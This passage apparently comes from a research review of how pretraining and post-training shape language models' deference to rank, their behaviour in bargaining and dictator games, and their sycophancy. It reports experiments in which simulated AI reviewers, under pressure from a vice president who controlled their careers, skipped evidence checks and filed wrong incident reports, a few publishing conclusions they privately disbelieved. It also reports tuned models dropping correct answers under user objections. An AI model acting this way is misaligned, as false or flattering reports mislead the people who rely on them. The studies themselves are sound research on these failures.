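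Vijjini and colleagues attribute these effects mainly to pretraining, because they found no significant difference between SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B. For Mistral, the persuasion gap was 3.4 points after SFT and 3.8 after DPO. This suggests DPO did little, but SFT could still have created the whole gap. A gap of the same size in the base models would make pretraining the better explanation, but the researchers didn't test those models.

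### Credentials, precedence and power over a career

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, proposes a more specific explanation, that models respond to rank when the prompt states a rule about it and mostly ignore the social signals that impress people. The proposal follows an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4.1 nano each rated how positive a film review was. The copies then received information about each other, saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. A copy counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

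In a pilot, the prompts gave the two copies different credentials, such as education and years of experience. The lower-status copy deferred 6 percentage points more often, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). In the main experiment, Barkett called one copy the senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. The junior then deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a gap of 35 points. Copies with equal status deferred about 43% of the time, so about half of the gap comes from the senior deferring less.

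Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior had almost no effect, and both models deferred about 75% of the time. Barkett suggests that the models somehow detect which of them is more capable. But with equal status, GPT-4.1 nano deferred more to the weaker model (76%) than to a copy of itself (43%), the opposite of what we would expect if it were deferring to ability. A simpler explanation is that two copies of one model often give the same rating, and a model can't move towards a partner it already agrees with.

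The result still counts against the idea that models follow stated rules of rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the same kind of rule and deferred just as often whether it was the senior, the junior or an equal, so such rules affect some models at most.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested how a colleague's rank affected a model's reporting in a simulated company. An internal software change had caused a 47-minute payments outage, but a colleague blamed an outside vendor. The model, acting as a reviewer, could open the records before writing an official report. Across 480 runs with ten models, reviewers wrongly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, 6.7% when the colleague was a senior lawyer with no power over the reviewer, and 20% when the colleague was a vice president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating.

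A follow-up experiment tested the colleague's title and power separately. Giving the colleague power raised the rate of wrong conclusions by 25 points, from 25% to 50% for a vice president and from 33% to 58% for an engineer. The title did not raise the rate, and reviewers made slightly fewer errors with the vice president. However, there were only 12 runs in each condition, so the true effect of a title could easily be above zero, and the effect of power falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). Two of the three models were included because they had proved sensitive in the main study, and the third, GPT-5.6 Terra, never made the error.

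| What the prompt establishes | What the researchers measured | Effect of higher rank |
|---|---|---|
| Better credentials (Barkett) | Gap in deference | 6 points |
| A higher-ranked job (Vijjini and colleagues) | Success at persuading | 1.6 to 6.4 points |
| The title of vice president (Ma and colleagues) | Wrong conclusions | −8 points |
| A senior whose judgement takes precedence (Barkett) | Gap in deference | 35 points |
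| Control over the reviewer's career (Ma and colleagues) | Wrong conclusions | 25 points |

Credentials, jobs and titles had small effects, while stated precedence and real power had large ones, although the measures differ and the sizes are only roughly comparable. This supports the first half of Barkett's explanation. The second half, that social status has no effect, is too strong, because all six models in the conversation study gave higher-ranked speakers a little more weight without any rule requiring it.

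In the company experiment, the vice president's power made checking riskier for the reviewer. Nobody told the reviewer to accept the vice president's view, so this experiment also isn't really about a rule of rank. Opening a restricted record used 20 minutes of a 30-minute deadline, and when the colleague had power, management could see that the reviewer had opened it and the reviewer gained a "career-risk" point. Reviewers facing the powerful vice president opened fewer records. All 42 reviewers that opened none reached the wrong conclusion, compared with 18.5% of the others. Reviewers published something they privately disbelieved in only 3 of the 480 runs.

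Milgram's subjects often complied under protest, whereas these reviewers mostly believed the false claim because they hadn't checked the evidence. A model that avoids laborious checks could behave this way without any special respect for authority. When Ma and colleagues changed the workflow to require an independent check of the evidence before the official report, none of 20 new runs blamed the vendor.

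Barkett attributes the effect of stated precedence to instruction-following training. That is plausible, but a base model continuing a story about a trainee and a senior expert might also have the trainee defer to the expert.

### A "base" condition without a base model

Some experiments that appear to include a base model use only post-trained assistants. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared "base" and "heavy" alignment in groups of five agents, all of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fully post-trained assistant. "Base" meant that an agent's prompt contained only a role, such as team leader or equal team member, with no ethical instructions. In the heavy condition, the prompt also listed ethical principles and told the agent to check each answer against them. The experiment didn't vary training, so it doesn't support conclusions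 about the effects of training.

The experiment varied power by giving some groups a visible leader, some a hidden coordinator who edited messages, and others no hierarchy. Among groups with heavy instructions, those with a hidden coordinator scored almost one standard deviation higher on a "dissociation" index than those with a visible leader. The hidden coordinators spoke less in public and wrote more in their private monologues, so secret power made them withdraw rather than dominate.

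The index measures less than its name suggests. The score rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. A group can therefore look more "dissociated" partly because its agents use more protective language. The ethical instructions had no significant overall effect on the index, though they reduced signs of deliberation in the agents' private writing.

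*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a larger project, with 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, and describes cases in which "alignment" made groups behave worse. The word can mislead here too, because it refers to instructions in the prompts of models that had already been through post-training. Giving these instructions to more members of a ten-agent group reduced an index of group pathology by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The English result held across three model families, while the Japanese one depended on the model.

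These results are a good reason to test written safety instructions in every language people will use them in. The model's training was the same with and without the instructions, so the results don't show that safety training backfires in Japanese. At most, they raise the possibility that restraint learned in training also varies by language.

### Testing the guard for suppression

No published prison or hierarchy simulation appears to compare a base model with its safety-tuned version. Simulations of tuned models alone can still rule out the strongest version of the suppression account, in which a tuned model abuses power only when told to. Guards with no assigned personality wrote toxic messages, and governments simulated with Claude were sometimes corrupt. But safety training may still suppress much of the abuse, and measuring how much requires a base model for comparison.

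The guard experiment would be fairly easy to adapt, and Llama3 is a good candidate because it usually kept its role and has a public base version. The prisoner's messages should be the same for the base and safety-trained versions. In the original study each model also played the prisoner, so a more hostile guard might have been responding to a more hostile prisoner. A program could write the speaker labels and stop each message at the next label, since a base model would otherwise probably write both sides of the conversation.

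Researchers would then compare the two guards with a blank, a respectful and an abusive description. If the tuned guard were less toxic than the base guard with the blank description but not with the abusive one, that would suggest masking. If it were more toxic with the blank description, neither suppression nor masking would explain the result, and most likely post-training would have made the model better at playing a harsh role.

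## Matched base and tuned models in bargaining and allocation games

Economic games are one of the few areas in which researchers have compared base models with their tuned versions on a large scale. The stakes are money rather than electric shocks or prison cells, and players can cheat a partner, punish one or share fairly. Most of the matched evidence comes from games in which both sides have some power, with much less from games in which one side decides what the other gets.

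### Predicting what people did

Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. The models didn't play. They predicted each person's next choice from the record of the game so far. (The people's opponents were also language models, though the players didn't know this for certain.)

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base wins | Tuned wins |
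|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round; the person accepts or rejects | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | A seller describes a good or bad product in each of 20 rounds; the person buys or doesn't | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | A seller and a buyer take turns naming a price; the person accepts, rejects or trades with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
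| Repeated matrix games | In the Prisoner's Dilemma the person cooperates or betrays; in the Battle of the Sexes both players gain by picking the same option but prefer different ones | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The researchers read each prediction from the model's answer probabilities. They calculated the correlation between the predicted probability of acceptance and what people did, counting acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0. The base model won a comparison if its correlation was higher than its tuned version's. Base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was still at least 5 to 1 when both models had the same format.

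The 120 pairs and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, fewer than half of which counted. The researchers dropped a pair from a game if either model put too little probability on valid answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. These exclusions make the base models' lead look larger, but base models still won 380 to 100 when every pair was included.

The number of wins doesn't measure how good the predictions were. In bargaining, base models predicted people's decisions much better than tuned models did, but neither predicted them well. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, and the tuned version had −0.03, which makes its predictions useless. No model reached 0.5 in that game, and a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in what people did.

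The study also reports a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁰ that such a lead would arise by chance. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although many of the models are closely related and a few pairs share a model. The advantage's appearance across all 23 families is more convincing.

### Where tuned models predict better

Tuned models won when there was no history to learn from.

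| Setting | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2,416 games that people played only once | 14 | 57 |
| 1,001 choices between two lotteries, with no other player | 28 | 62 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |

Of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is too large to attribute to chance. The results change sharply in all three games after the first round, with base models winning 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

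Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour people approve of and away from what people actually do. Raters tend to reward fair and cooperative answers. By the formula for preference training, this makes bluffing and retaliation less probable, though both are common once players have a history together. The persuasion game results fit this explanation well. Only a seller who knows the product's quality can lie about it, and base models won 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the quality, but only 2.3 to 1 when the seller didn't.

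In one-shot games, tuned models may have learned the textbook solution rather than learned to expect kindness. The researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it, so moving towards the equilibrium improved the predictions. But the equilibrium describes strategic self-interest. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call fair or cooperative.

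### Has training damaged the models' ability to predict?

Shapira and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that post-training makes models worse at prediction in general, because tuned models predict better than base models in one-shot games and lotteries. But post-training might still have made models worse at using a long record of one person's choices. Tuned models predict worse than base models when such a record exists, and a longer game brings both more text to follow and more opportunities to retaliate.

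A larger study suggests that retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Many of these experiments involve no opponent to bluff or retaliate against. In one, participants decide whether items such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. Base models predicted responses better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, and the largest gaps were in language and reasoning tasks.

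The effect was consistent but small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models. It has grown in recent models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Confidence alone doesn't explain the effect. Tuned models are often more confident than base models, and this measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but Binz and colleagues found that tuned models also picked the most likely human answer less often.

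This seems to conflict with the tuned models' wins on lotteries, but the two studies measured different things. Binz and colleagues scored predictions of individual responses, using transcripts that included each person's earlier answers, while the lottery test compared a model's prediction with the share of about 30 people who chose each gamble. *SimBench* (2025) suggests another reason. It tested 13 matched pairs on predicting the distribution of people's answers, and found that instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt on questions where they were divided. A model that has learned one widely accepted answer will do well in the first case and badly in the second.

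Earlier comparisons found that tuning affects models' opinions and biases in different ways. According to the summary by Shapira and colleagues, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF narrowed the opinions a model expressed towards those of particular groups. In 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues found that RLHF-tuned models failed to reproduce the biases in how people answer surveys, while Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that the base models lacked. Joseph Suh and colleagues reported in 2025 that tuned models were much worse than base models at predicting public opinion without examples. So post-training doesn't simply remove human biases. Its effect can also depend on the developer. When *Whose Norms?* (2026) set a culture's norms against a person's own preferences, instruction tuning moved Llama and Qwen models towards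 the preferences and DeepSeek and Mistral models towards the norms.

### Why the selfish persona changed so little

If the masking account is right, a selfish role prompt should narrow the base models' lead. In the bargaining and negotiation games, Shapira and colleagues tried several personas, including one that told the model to maximize personal gain:

| Persona | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
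| None | 101 | 5 |
| Selfish | 100 | 6 |
| Values fairness | 98 | 4 |
| Goes by gut feeling | 102 | 4 |
| No experience of such games | 104 | 5 |

The selfish persona clearly doesn't close the gap. This is some evidence against masking, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers scored predictions by correlation, which ignores their overall level. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that someone accepts a good offer and a 70% chance that they accept a bad one. If a selfish persona lowers these to 40% and 20%, the model now expects much tougher behaviour, but its correlation with what people did doesn't change. The persona could therefore have made tuned models far more selfish without changing whether base or tuned models scored higher.

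Assuming that people are always selfish also doesn't explain retaliation well. A person who rejects a reasonable offer after an insulting one is reacting to the earlier offer, and may lose money by doing so. Telling a model to maximize personal gain might not help it predict retaliation.

The scoring method also weakens the main interpretation. Base models' wins show that they were better at telling which offers people would accept, but not that tuned models expected people to be too kind. To test that, we need the models' average predictions. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) provides some evidence, though only for a tuned model. The researchers collected instructions from 108 versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and another has to accept the result, and asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people facing each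 decision. It predicted more giving than there really was. We would expect this error from a model that describes approved behaviour, but without results from GPT-4's base version we can't tell whether post-training caused it.

### Playing is different from predicting

A model can predict that people will cooperate and still defect when it plays. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how models play in seven model families, comparing the base model, a version after SFT and a version after further training with preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table shows how often they chose the cooperative action in five of the games, averaged over four payoff levels.

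| Cooperative action | Base | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a pool that grows and that everyone shares | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take only a little from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Pay a cost to give the other players a benefit | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer for a task that only one player needs to do | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that fails if too few players join | 87% | 76% | 78% |

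Post-training lowered cooperation in every game in the table, and most of the drop had happened by the end of SFT. Cooperation should have risen if post-training simply made models behave in ways that raters approve of. Tuned models also reacted more to a longer history. When models saw 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after further training.

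Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may stop cooperating after its partner does, which gives the partner a reason not to cooperate either. If so, tuned models retaliate more in their own play, although they seem worse at predicting when people will retaliate. The two results are compatible, but they make it hard to describe post-training as a general shift towards niceness.

Part of the drop may have occurred because base models hardly take the payoffs into account. In the third game, they cooperated 53–54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice, whether the benefit to the others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. A model choosing this way would look moderately cooperative, and training it to follow the instructions could look like a loss of goodwill. Base models can't have been choosing at random in every game, since they volunteered less often as the cost of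 volunteering rose. Still, their higher rate of cooperation isn't good evidence that they care more about their partners.

Single choices can also be misleading about the effects of training. In the shared-pool game, the models with further training contributed about 9 points more often than the SFT models when each made one isolated decision, but this difference disappeared over 200 rounds.

### When the other player has little or no power

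In all of the repeated games, players can respond to bad treatment. The dictator game removes this possibility, so it is the closest of these games to unchecked power. The ultimatum game gives the second player a small amount of power, because they can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing.

The closest thing to a matched test of these games is an old paper, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023), which tested GPT-3 models with and without instruction tuning on short stories about sharing. The models chose among a generous split, an equal split and a stingy one. Larger instruction-tuned models chose the equal split more often and were more likely to recommend rejecting a stingy offer. Size made little difference in models without instruction tuning, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that the tuning plays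 a crucial role.

That is reasonable evidence that tuning affected sharing in GPT-3, but it doesn't show how much money either kind of model would keep. The options were whole splits rather than amounts, and the researchers focused on trends with model size instead of comparing models pair by pair. The ultimatum game was also unusual because only the person refusing lost anything by it, so it measured willingness to protest rather than the use of a threat. Some of the stories were also flawed. One of the tested models, text-davinci-002, had written about half of the stories, and when the researchers checked a sample that paid reviewers had approved, they disagreed with 28% of the approvals.

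No newer study appears to test a base model and its own tuned version on the dictator or ultimatum game. The recent results come from tuned models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering, running each model 100 times. In the dictator game, human dictators give away about 28% on average.

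| Models | Share given by ordinary version | Share given by reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The ordinary versions therefore kept between 50% and 59% of the money, compared with about 72% for people. Other studies have found similar generosity. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), models tended to split the money equally, though Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave most of it away and Qwen kept more.

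Reasoning reduced giving in all four families. The extra training that reasoning models receive could be responsible, but a model can also become less generous without any change to its weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model with extended thinking on or off. In a related game about contributing to a shared pool, Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through 15 steps of reasoning, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%.

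DeepSeek-R1's average gift is almost the same as the human average, but its gifts vary much less. Their standard deviation was only about 4 percentage points, whereas some people give nothing and others give half. This lack of variety is common among current models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on nine games, surveys and personality tasks. The leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed between 53% and 70% of the human spread. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93%, so additional training doesn't have to make behaviour more uniform.

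Generosity in the dictator game doesn't reliably carry over to other games. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half of its money but cooperated in only 3 of 100 one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, while GPT-4o gave almost the same amount and cooperated in 95 of 100.

In the ultimatum game, tuned models differ in how much unfairness they will accept. *Assessing Social Alignment* found that GPT-3.5 rejected most kinds of offer more often than people do, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more often. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B behaved more like people, but switched more suddenly from rejecting to accepting as offers improved. These differences suggest that post-training does not have a single effect on how readily models submit to a stronger player.

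### What dictator games can tell us about power

Tuned models with complete control over a sum of money are usually more generous to the other player than people are. The suppression account predicts this, but so might an explanation based on pretraining, since books and websites contain a lot of advice to share equally.

A role assigned in the prompt can easily change the result. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the dictator game to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three prompts. The model gave 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when described as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish. Its giving was therefore similar under the neutral and generous prompts, but one word was enough to bring it below the human average.

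That pattern looks like masking, but a base model might respond similarly to the word "selfish". If the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave about 28% with a neutral prompt and 22% with a selfish one, tuning would have raised giving only in the neutral case, as expected under masking. If it gave 46% and 22%, tuning would have changed nothing. If it gave 28% and 5%, tuning would have increased generosity in both roles, as expected under the suppression account. Shapira and colleagues tested both versions of this model, so the missing comparison should be fairly easy to run.

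The neutral prompt may not be neutral for a tuned model, either. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the baseline version of the dictator game tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, then asks it to divide $100 with another player. Giving money away is an obvious way to be helpful. *Benevolent Dictators?* also found that the longer system prompts that DeepSeek and Grok use made several models significantly more generous.

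Even a matched comparison of how models share money would leave open how they use power. The dollars are imaginary, so the model loses nothing by being generous, and an even split is an obvious fair answer. A prison guard who must keep order has no equally simple rule to follow, so a model that always gives away half of its money could still write a cruel guard.

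## Comparing checkpoints stage by stage for deference to authority

Researchers can measure a mild form of submission to authority with quiz questions. They choose questions the model answers correctly, add a wrong answer attributed to a professor, and check whether the model adopts it. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so researchers can put the same questions to the base model, the SFT version and the version after preference training.

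Two behaviours in these tests are easy to confuse. *Deference* means giving a claim or order more weight because of who makes it. *Capitulation* means dropping an answer already given when someone objects, whoever that person is. Recent studies reach different conclusions about which stage of training produces submission, partly because some measured deference and others capitulation.

### Claims from professors, strangers and users

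Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and versions trained from it. They used OLMo-2 at four stages, Tülu 3 at three stages after pretraining, and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there are four base models. All the checkpoints have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Each prompt had one extra sentence before a multiple-choice question. In one version, the user wrote "I think the answer is B". In others, the user attributed that answer to a professor who specializes in the topic, a stranger in the next seat, or a stranger who is almost always wrong about such things. A control sentence only mentioned that B was one of the options. The researchers measured the model's probability for each letter with and without the sentence.

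They then calculated three things. The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the answer named in the sentence:

gap = log(probability of own answer / probability of named answer)

The *push* is how much of this lead the sentence takes away:

push = gap without the sentence − gap with the sentence

A *flip* happens when the named answer becomes the model's first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. The logarithms are natural, so a push of 1 divides the odds in favour of the model's own answer by about 2.7.

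In this invented example, the right answer is C and a professor says it is B. The professor's claim divides the odds of C over B by 6 in both models, which is a push of 1.79 (the natural log of 6).

| | Probability of C and B at first | Odds at first | Gap at first | Odds after the claim | Gap after the claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% and 20% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 1 to 2 | −0.69 | Flips to B |
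| Tuned model | 96% and 1% | 96 to 1 | 4.56 | 16 to 1 | 2.77 | Stays with C |

The professor influenced both models equally, but only the base model changed its answer. Anyone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less deferential.

Real models differ in much the same way. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up about two to twenty times as large. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by only a few points, so the models became much firmer in their answers without gaining much knowledge. A larger lead also makes a wrong answer harder to correct. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (Yao et al., 2026), which compared base and instruction-tuned models in six families, also found that tuning mainly widens this lead rather than making models less responsive to pressure.

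### Base models already rank their sources

To test whether training after pretraining changes which sources a model defers to, Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences by how strongly each one swayed the model. They chose ten differences in the ranking, such as the professor swaying the model more than the unreliable stranger, and checked whether each had the same direction in a base model and its released version. The direction matched in 196 of 200 comparisons, which covered the ten differences across five pairs of models and four sets of questions. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

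This is strong evidence that training preserves the broad ranking, but weaker evidence about authority. Only one of the ten differences compares a high-status source with a low-status one. Most of the others concern how forcefully someone words a claim, or whether anyone makes a claim at all. In two of them, a user who insists on an answer has more influence than the professor, so even in base models the professor isn't the most influential speaker.

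Much of the push does not depend on who is speaking, because mentioning option B alone produced between half and all of the professor's effect. In the base models, the professor added only about 1 to the push beyond this mention. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor added between 2 and 4, which divides the odds by between 7 and 55. In Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, the professor's influence stayed about the same as in the base model.

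Post-training strengthened deference to the professor in three of the five lineages, as the added-deference account predicts. It also increased the influence of the user's own opinion in those lineages, so the change wasn't specific to credentials. The models' leads grew too, and training that amplified all of a model's preferences would increase both the push and the lead. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from greater respect for professors and how much from this general amplification.

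Listening more to a professor isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a professor is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong options. A rational listener should then multiply the odds of the answer the professor names by 27, which is a push of 3.3. By that standard, the released models' extra push of 2 to 4 is not obviously too large.

The unreliable stranger is a better test of whether models treat claims as evidence. If the stranger is right only 5% of the time, naming B should make B *less* probable. But in every checkpoint, every sentence that endorsed an option made that option more probable. Base models treated the unreliable stranger's claim about the same as a bare mention, and the released models discounted it slightly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this more precisely, with prompts that attribute a wrong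 answer to a source and state the percentage of questions the source gets right.

Model size also affects who has the most influence. In the Llama 3.1 base models, the user's advantage over the professor shrank from 0.75 at 8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 70 billion. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the gap went from 0.5 in the user's favour to 0.5 in the professor's as size increased. These changes in push can't come from post-training, because base models have had none. Larger base models seem to learn from text alone that a specialist's word should count for more than an ordinary person's.

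### Objections after the model has answered

Capitulation showed a very different pattern. In this test, the model first answered the question, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or naming another answer. Yao and colleagues divided the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by the size of the original gap, to compare models at similar levels of firmness.

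The Llama, Qwen and Mistral base models mostly kept their answers. They dropped no more than 20% of their answers in any firmness group, except for Qwen's two least firm groups, and almost none in the firmest. Every tuned checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model at comparable firmness. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 dropped nearly all of them. In the firmest fifth, the released models dropped between 6% and 52%.

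Deference to authority was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest at the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, whereas in OLMo-2 it increased at every stage. The researchers had to exclude the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

Objections that named a wrong answer were much more effective. Tuned models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. For most tuned models, firmness no longer did much to prevent switching, and OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. The Llama 3.1 base model also switched on about half of the questions, regardless of firmness.

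A base model may keep its answer under a bare objection simply because its prompt already contains the answer "C", and repeating a letter from earlier in a text is often a good prediction. Copying would also help explain why naming B works so much better, because B then becomes the most recent letter. If this is right, the base model isn't resisting the user in any meaningful sense. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's hypothesis about repeated button presses relies on the same tendency to copy.

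The user in these conversations has no special standing, so the results show capitulation rather than deference to authority. To link the two, researchers would have to attribute the same objection to a professor, a stranger and the user, and compare how often the model gives in to each at every stage of training.

### Does SFT account for most of it?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training begins. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each training stage on three benchmarks, which measure whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, agrees with a user's opinions, and flatters or validates people who ask for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score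 in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure is a share of the whole score, including the base model's contribution. It comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion benchmark, where the model agreed with the user 72% of the time before post-training, 85% after SFT and 92% after preference training. SFT therefore accounts for a little under two-thirds of the increase. In OLMo 3, the largest increase on that benchmark came after preference training, when reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised agreement from 82% to 94%. These results make it hard to blame preference training alone, but they don't show that its contribution is negligible.

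The rebuttal benchmark is the most relevant to authority. After the model answers correctly, the user claims that a particular wrong answer is right. Of the four styles of rebuttal, one only states the wrong answer, one adds that the user is an expert in the field, one gives an explanation, and one cites an invented paper. Yang and colleagues pool the four styles, so their scores don't show how much the claim of expertise adds.

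On this benchmark, base models gave way more often than the final models in all three families (59–78% against 43–68%). Every rebuttal here names an answer, whereas the objections that base models resisted named none, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two findings. Half of the rebuttals also appear in a new prompt before the question, which makes them more like the professor's claim than an objection such as "Are you sure?"

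The format probably also made the base models look more deferential. Tuned models received the rebuttal as a chat message and could reply as they liked, while the base model's text continued from the label "Revised Answer:", which usually precedes a revised answer. The scoring also counted any change from right to wrong, even if the new answer wasn't the one the user had named. A base model that is unreliable at arithmetic could therefore solve a problem correctly and then fail on the second attempt without being influenced by the user.

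The separate results for the benchmark's two subjects support this suspicion. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, SFT | Maths, final | Medicine, base | Medicine, SFT | Medicine, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 37% | 25% | 66% | 86% | 80% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77% | 47% | 61% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 55% | 28% | 25% | 61% | 80% | 72% |

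Base models gave way more often than final models, but mainly in maths. On medical questions, SFT made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more likely to give way, and their final versions still gave way more often than their base models. OLMo 3 hardly changed. In a SmolLM3 checkpoint taken after extra training on reasoning, between pretraining and SFT, the rate of giving way fell from 66% to 8% in maths but rose slightly, to 70%, in medicine. The fall in maths evidently came from better arithmetic and had little to do with respect for the user.

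### Why preference training raised capitulation in one model

The strongest case that preference training increases deference comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, then challenged the correct answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert says the answer is definitely wrong, without naming another answer. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show how much of the 12% came from SFT.

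OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 appear in both of these studies, which makes it possible to compare their results directly.

| Model | Study and type of challenge | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12% | 32% | 33% |
| OLMo 3 | Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 | Yang and colleagues, wrong answer named | 60% | 64% | 68% |
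| Tülu 3 | Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Tülu 3 | Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 | Yang and colleagues, wrong answer named | 51% | 45% | 46% |

The findings conflict less than they appear to. For OLMo 3, DPO greatly increased capitulation to bare challenges but made little difference when the user named an answer, because the SFT version already capitulated so often. For Tülu 3, both studies, like Yao and colleagues, found that DPO reduced capitulation.

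OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 learned from different preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected answer. The large model gives in to bare challenges 14% of the time and the tiny one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on these pairs, it gave in more than a third of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%, but the model's general accuracy also suffered. Training Tülu 3 on OLMo 3's preference data raised its rate from 11% to 29%, so the data matters more here than the base model.

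Almost none of this data showed a model giving in to a user. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 11% of the time. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's analysis, preference training causes sycophancy by amplifying a reward for agreement. Here the model seems instead to have become sycophantic by picking up the habits of the model that wrote the preferred answers, without anyone rewarding those habits.

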